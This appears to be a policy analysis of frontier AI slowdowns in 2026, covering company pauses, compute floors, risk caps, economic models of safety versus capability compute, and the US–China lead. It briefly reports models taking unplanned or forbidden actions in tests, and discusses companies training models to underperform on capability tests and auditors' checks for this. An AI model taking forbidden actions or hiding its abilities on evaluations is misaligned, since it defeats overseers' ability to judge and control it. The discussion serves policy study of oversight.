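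The defence argument is convincing only for models that defenders will use. Delaying a model that would strengthen hospitals' computer security reduces safety, but if the company would have used the chips to train a better assistant for writing advertisements, the loss is mainly commercial. OpenAI also has a financial interest in this argument because it sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

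### Too little, or too convenient

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, not case-by-case decisions. He added that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. The September halt supports his point about controls, since OpenAI had to stop again within about a month of restarting its largest run.

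In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi calls even the high standard that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate". He sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or of how the company would find out if it was wrong. This is a serious gap in Anthropic's promise to stop if it changes its mind, because the company has not said what evidence would change it.

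Other critics think the announcements served the companies' own interests. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei published his essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that the company had earlier described the same delay to investors as a risk. The share price rose by about 7% on the morning the essay appeared, but this is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because an important stock index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy. Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of the video company Argil, objects that Amodei's proposed rules would let large developers with many lawyers keep others out, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published on Freedom Bunker, a blog hostile to Amodei's plan.

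Anthropic could have had good reasons for the delay even if it also benefited from it. Tech Trenches is scornful of the announcement but believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The commercial motive is a better reason to doubt how much Anthropic gave up than to doubt the delay itself. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay did not stop the products that would earn money that autumn.

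### What outsiders cannot check

The public never saw a dated plan for the November run and may not learn when pretraining begins. Independent evaluators working inside Anthropic could in principle compare the two dates and check whether anyone used a new model for capability research during its first 14 days. But thezvi reports that AI companies have not given such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

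Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring, or find out how often its teams paused an activity because they could not clear an alert within 30 minutes. A month with no pauses might mean that the models behaved well, that the monitors missed something, or that the teams cleared alerts too readily. To tell these apart, outsiders would need OpenAI to publish the number of alerts and the reasons for clearing them.

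The companies face a version of this problem with each other. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In September, Altman told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

Google's public record shows little sign of a slowdown. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although it is among the companies that have reported models taking unplanned or forbidden actions in tests since July. These models came from earlier work, so their release doesn't prove that Google kept up its pace of training. For the same reason, OpenAI's and Anthropic's autumn releases don't prove that their pauses had no effect. Anthropic's delay should show only when the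 model it would have begun training in November is due for release.

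## Which work should give up compute for safety research

A developer that wants to give safety research more compute can take it from customers or from capability research. Two American groups published proposals in August 2026. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, would have the government limit capability research. The Institute for Progress would wait until AI research passes an agreed danger threshold. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, later built a mathematical model that compares the two sources of compute.

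### Floors, an age limit and a cap on risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. The group sees this as a stopgap until the government can enforce something better.

Two minimum shares of compute could replace the pause. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for capability research. At Anthropic, the customer minimum would at least double the share that paying and free users had in the first half of 2026. All the extra compute would come from research and internal use.

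Independent auditors with extensive inside access would check how companies used their chips. The AI Futures Project would start the safety floor at about 5%, so that companies could do little harm by secretly using all of that compute for capability research. The government would raise the floor to 25% once the rules seemed to be producing real safety research.

As an alternative to floors, a rule could let companies keep their chips but bar them from using their newest models for AI research until nine months after those models finished training. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much shorter version of this rule. Auditors would have to examine how a model was being used and decide whether that counted as AI research.

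In the long run, the group prefers a cap on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work in the coming period will cause a catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below, for instance, 1% a month. A company could meet the cap by slowing down, using safer but less efficient methods, or withdrawing a model that misbehaves. This flexibility is the cap's main advantage over floors. Its main weakness is that it depends on the assessors' judgement, and companies would press them to report low risks.

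A cap of 1% a month is also very loose. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% after about 17 months and 60% after 30. The AI Futures Project itself calls the 1% figure enormously high and notes that the US aviation authority allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### Moving compute only after a threshold

The Institute for Progress does not think that automated AI research justifies moving compute yet. It wants CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to work out with companies and outside experts what would justify it. The institute's illustrative thresholds include models improving faster than a set rate, an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and misaligned models causing more than a set amount of harm.

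If AI research passed a threshold, the government would consider giving companies incentives to move chips and researchers from the riskiest automated research to safety research, defences against AI-enabled attacks, or serving customers and developing new applications. CAISI's guidelines would explain how to do this while keeping the companies commercially viable. The institute's list of what the guidelines should contain includes triggers but no release condition.

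The institute thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce such rules within the United States. An agreement with another country would need technical checks. Meters could record a data centre's power use, which tends to have large coordinated peaks during training and to be flatter during inference. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of jobs to see whether the results match. A trusted AI system could read confidential records, report only whether the company had kept to the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. None of these methods is ready, and by the institute's estimate barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

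A threshold avoids a slowdown if the danger never appears, but officials have to notice when AI research passes it and act in time. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees that models have reached a milestone, they may already have passed a more dangerous one. It would therefore test a minimum share of 5% to 20% of compute for safety research now, and slow development sharply once companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. In August, team members' median estimates for when this would happen ranged from 2027 to 2030.

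Fist, Khan and colleagues at the institute are less sure that slowing down is a good idea. They write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they don't know whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, especially if the government regulates badly.

### How Gan's model works

Gan's model starts with one developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. It covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, and the developer's total compute doubles every six months.

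Capability grows at a rate proportional to the square root of the compute used for research, so a quarter of the compute gives half the speed. Better models also speed up research, so by the end the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. The developer therefore needs about 15 months for the first half of the progress and three for the second.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. If s is the share of compute it receives, each month adds

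0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/5%)).

The first ½ stands for learning that needs no compute of its own, for instance from studying models already in use. The square root means each additional chip adds less than the one before.

The hazard is the chance per month of losing control of AI, given that it has not happened yet. In the model it equals

(danger of models in use + danger of each step × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

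Models in use pose a risk for as long as people use them, so this risk grows with time. Training a stronger model adds a second risk because nobody yet knows the model's properties. This risk depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. Both risks are greater for more capable models, and safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds 1.03 to S, which cuts every later hazard by almost two thirds.

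Slowing down therefore exposes people to each dangerous model for longer, but it also lets them learn more about safety before a stronger one arrives. In Gan's main case, the benefit of learning more outweighs the harm of longer exposure.

### What each source costs

If customers give up the compute, new models arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. Gan assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of the customers' compute, so losing 10% of that compute reduces the value by only about 5%. Each further cut of the same size reduces the value by more.

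If the compute comes from capability research, customers keep their chips but wait longer for better models. Each percentage point taken delays the end of the process by about three days. The developer also has to wait longer before it no longer needs chips for capability research and can give them to customers.

The table compares moving one percentage point of compute to safety research from either source. It starts from a plan in which customers have already given up some compute, so safety research has 14.77% and customers have 35.23%.

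| | From customers | From capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Compute gained by safety research | 1 point | 1 point |
| Reduction in total hazard | 100 | 125 |
| Service lost, if customers can use all the chips that research frees at the end | 100 | 168 |
| Service lost, if they can use none of them | 100 | 94 |

Taking the point from research reduces the hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers, because safety researchers have more time before each new level of capability. Research is the better source as long as customers lose less than 25% more service. Customers should therefore give up the compute in the third row, where they lose 68% more, and research should give it up in the last row, where customers lose slightly less.

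Under Gan's threshold, which work should give up compute depends on whether customers would receive more or less than 63.5% of all compute after capability research ends. If they would receive more, finishing that research early is worth a lot to them, so they should give up some compute now for extra safety research. If they would receive less, a delay matters less to them, so capability research should give up compute too.

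This threshold depends on capability research stopping for good once AI surpasses human scientists, which in the model frees its chips for other uses. A real company might instead keep using the chips to build stronger models. Customers would then gain less from AI surpassing human scientists sooner, which is a reason to take compute from capability research.

### A worked case

Suppose a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of their service over the 18 months. That allows the developer to cut their share of compute from 45% to 35.23% and raise the safety share from 5% to 14.77%. Safety research then gets almost three times as much compute, but it learns only 36% faster, because

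½ + ½√(14.77/5) = 1.36.

At this faster rate, safety researchers learn as much in 18 months as they otherwise would in about 24. The modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

The same loss of service reduces risk more if customers bear it early. In one plan, the developer gives safety research 25.8% of its compute for about 12 months, until capability has covered 30% of the distance, and 5% afterwards. By then its researchers have learned as much as they normally would in 20 months, compared with 16 under the constant share, and the risk falls to 52.1%. A plan with twelve steps starts by giving safety research more than a third of compute and reduces the risk to 51%.

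Giving compute to safety research early works better because the resulting knowledge protects against nearly all the danger, three quarters of which comes in the last three months. Customers also lose less, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at the start. Letting the developer cut capability research as well lowers the risk by at most another 0.9 points for the same loss of service.

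The source of the compute matters more when the sacrifice is larger. Once customers have lost about 30% of the value of their service, it is better to take further compute from capability research, even if customers could use every chip that this research frees at the end.

### What the numbers depend on

The 75% risk is a judgement that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, which also judged that its risk cap could reduce the risk to 40%. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would produce the same reduction. The model's results therefore depend on both judgements and are not evidence for them. If the pause reduced the risk only to 50%, safety research would be less productive, and the twelve-step plan would leave a risk of 58% instead of 51%.

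The same plan reduces a starting risk of 25% to 14%, and a starting risk of 5% to 2.6%. It removes nearly half of the accumulated hazard in each case, and the 63.5% threshold stays the same. Someone who thinks the AI Futures Project is far too pessimistic can still use the model to compare the two sources of compute, but should expect a much smaller benefit from moving compute.

The threshold changes under other assumptions. If nine tenths of safety learning needed no compute, extra chips would add little to it, and slowing research would be the better choice however many chips customers could use. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the compute should come from customers even if they could use none of the freed chips.

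The answer also depends on how much compute already goes to capability research. Gan finds that if the share is above 64%, capability research should give up compute regardless of what customers could use later. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and safety research. Excluding free users and safety research lowers the minimum to about 62%, so the true share could be above or below 64%. OpenAI's share was about half in 2025, so its answer depends on what customers could use later.

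Gan also makes an argument that doesn't depend on an exact share. Anthropic already turns away demand to keep chips for research, so it must value research compute more than the revenue it gives up, partly because research helps it stay ahead of competitors. A regulator who also counts the risk of catastrophe would value research compute less than Anthropic does.

The model also assumes that danger ends when AI surpasses human scientists, for example because that AI helps people control its successors. If the danger from models in use instead continues undiminished after that point, the probability of catastrophe is 99.98% at full speed, and raising safety research to 14.5% lowers it only to 99.25%. The threshold barely changes in this case. The model is therefore more useful for choosing which work should give up compute than for deciding how much safety research is enough.

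### Several developers

A developer with no competitors cannot lose the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that compete in this race and divide their resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

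If the market is large enough, companies race to build AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, explains that a company suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why some executives race and ask for regulation at the same time.

In the model, regulators who only limit compute could make companies less safe where few of them compete. Giving each company more resources in that case can reduce the risk because the company can do more safety research. A safety floor avoids this problem by preventing companies under competitive pressure from cutting safety research below the required share.

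But a safety floor may do little about speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the model to three companies racing for a commercial prize. They finish in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common limit on research that maximises their joint payoff. Requiring each company to use 25% of its compute for safety reduces the risk from 75% to 53.6%, while the common limit reduces it to 4.1%.

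That last figure needs caution because, by the model's formula, taking 69 months means giving capability research less than 0.1% of compute, which is close to a ban. The low risk also depends on safety researchers learning at an undiminished rate for almost six years. The comparison still supports limiting capability research directly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

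Researchers disagree about how much one company can achieve by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a believable promise to develop more slowly should make competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every company.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, suggests that whether companies pause or race can depend on how far their models are already ahead of what safety research can handle. In one pattern of behaviour in its two-company model, equally advanced companies both pause if this gap is small but both race if it is large. They may race even when safety research progresses almost as fast as capability can grow. Companies may therefore need to move compute to safety research early and agree on how fast to develop their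 models.

### Telling safety research from capability research

Any safety floor needs a way to decide what counts as safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. The company knows far more about such work than a regulator does, and has a reason to classify it as safety research.

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these decisions by requiring companies to publish the work they do with safety compute. A company that used this compute to find a better training method would pay for the discovery, and all its competitors could use it. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published its results and code. They could approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, but would make sure that any capability advance became public.

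Requiring publication may make the research less useful, because a company might keep its newest models and methods out of the published experiments. Safety researchers would then study systems that differ from the ones that matter. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and suggests a private safety floor as a competitive alternative. Auditors would judge whether the work is really safety research and estimate how much the company gains from any capability advances. This brings back the difficult decisions, but the auditors would at least see the real work.

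Gan tested what happens if each chip used for safety research advances capability a fifth as much as one used for capability research. With the fixed split for this test, 50% for capability research and 14.5% for safety, the risk is 58.7%, almost the same as the 58.1% before. But capability advances faster, so customers lose less service, and the regulator could have required more safety research for the same loss of service.

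Gan chose this split by minimax regret across 13 assumptions about how safety research works. It did as well as the best constant split in nearly every case where safety work didn't also improve the company's models, but left the risk up to 5.9 points higher than necessary when the work did improve them. In this model, measuring how much a company's safety work improves its models would therefore be more valuable than measuring exactly how productive the safety research is.

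### How companies could get around the rules

A company could meet the 70% customer floor and still use the chips set aside for customers for its own development. It could pay an outside firm, which would count as a customer, to run its models on millions of tasks, then buy the results as training data. It could also train on records of ordinary customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on anything saved from outsiders' use of their models.

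Pausing training would not stop all progress. A company could produce a large stock of training data before the pause to use afterwards, and during the pause engineers could still find ways to run models with fewer chips.

If the government adjusted the floors based on how capable models were, a company could train its models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could look for this by training a copy of the model on similar tasks and checking whether hidden ability appears. They could also have AI systems search the company's research records for signs of such training. The problems with testing GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that these checks may not always work.

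Whistleblower protections and large fines would make cheating riskier, because many engineers would have to know about it. The floors are also harder for a government to misuse than a risk cap, because they apply the same number to every company. Under a risk cap, a government that wanted to punish a company could pressure assessors to overstate its risk, and the bias would be hard to prove.

### When a constant share slows progress

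The AI Futures Project itself objects that floors gain most of their time too early. The greatest danger comes near the end, when models improve fastest and capable AI could help most with safety research.

Gan's equations show how large this effect is. The table gives how long each half of the progress takes when capability research has a constant share of compute.

| Share for capability research | First half | Second half | Total |
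|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18.0 months |
| 25% | 18.8 months | 3.3 months | 22.1 months |
| 10% | 24.5 months | 3.7 months | 28.2 months |
| 5% | 29.2 months | 4.0 months | 33.1 months |

Cutting the share from 50% to 5% adds about 15 months, but only one of them comes in the second half. The developer's total compute grows during the delay. After 20 months of doubling every six months, 5% of it equals 50% of the starting amount. By then the developer's models are also better at research.

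A share that fell over time would delay the second half more. A ceiling on the absolute amount of compute for capability research would do the same, but companies would object more strongly as the rest of their compute grew.

The early months are useful if safety researchers can learn from weaker models. Putting the 70% and 25% floors into Gan's equations reduces the risk from 75% to about 12%, even though the delay comes mostly at the beginning. This result assumes that everything people learn early remains just as useful for much stronger models. If early knowledge instead loses half its protective effect by the end, giving safety research 14.5% of compute leaves a risk of 77%, compared with 58% in the main version. One of the most important open questions about floors is therefore whether safety knowledge carries over to stronger models.

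### The lead over China

American companies that slow down may lose their lead to Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project put that lead at four to eight months in August 2026, and the Institute for Progress at about eight. A 15-month delay would be longer than either estimate, although American companies would still make progress during it.

Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because much of their progress depends on American models. They train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation, and copy techniques that American companies have already shown to work. An analysis on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. It concludes that compute limits would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

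The estimate is rough. The Institute for Progress reached a similar one by calculating that the difference in compute should give American companies a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases about half of that lead. Evidence on distillation is scarce, and American companies are trying to prevent it. Anthropic reports early signs that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If such safeguards last, the American lead should grow, but a slowdown in the United States would then do less to slow China.

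The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. The United States could resume full speed if China came too close. The group also says that American companies cannot yet protect their models against theft by a foreign government. If they race ahead, China may therefore soon have the same models, while a slower pace would leave time to improve security.

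Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan takes the 12 months from the AI Futures Project as an assumption, so the model does not confirm that estimate. But the catch-up time in the model depends heavily on chips. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. This result supports the Institute for Progress's case for stricter controls on chip exports, which the institute thinks could add several months to the lead.

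A racing follower also changes which rule works best. In the model, the risk cap and the limit on the age of research models make the leader safer but raise the risk for the world as a whole. Both slow the leader mainly near the end, when the follower can catch up and have very capable, dangerous models of its own. Floors spread the delay over the whole period, so some of it comes early. That early delay seems like a weakness when only one country matters, but it helps when a rival refuses to slow down.

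An agreement between the two countries would remove much of this difficulty, but it becomes harder to keep over time. Compute continues to grow during a pause, so a country that secretly resumed development could overtake the other sooner, and inspectors would have less time to notice. In Gan's example, the gains from cooperating cover the cost of sufficient monitoring for 18.9 months. The agreement could last 25.5 months if both countries also did verified safety research, or 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring were halved instead. The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause.
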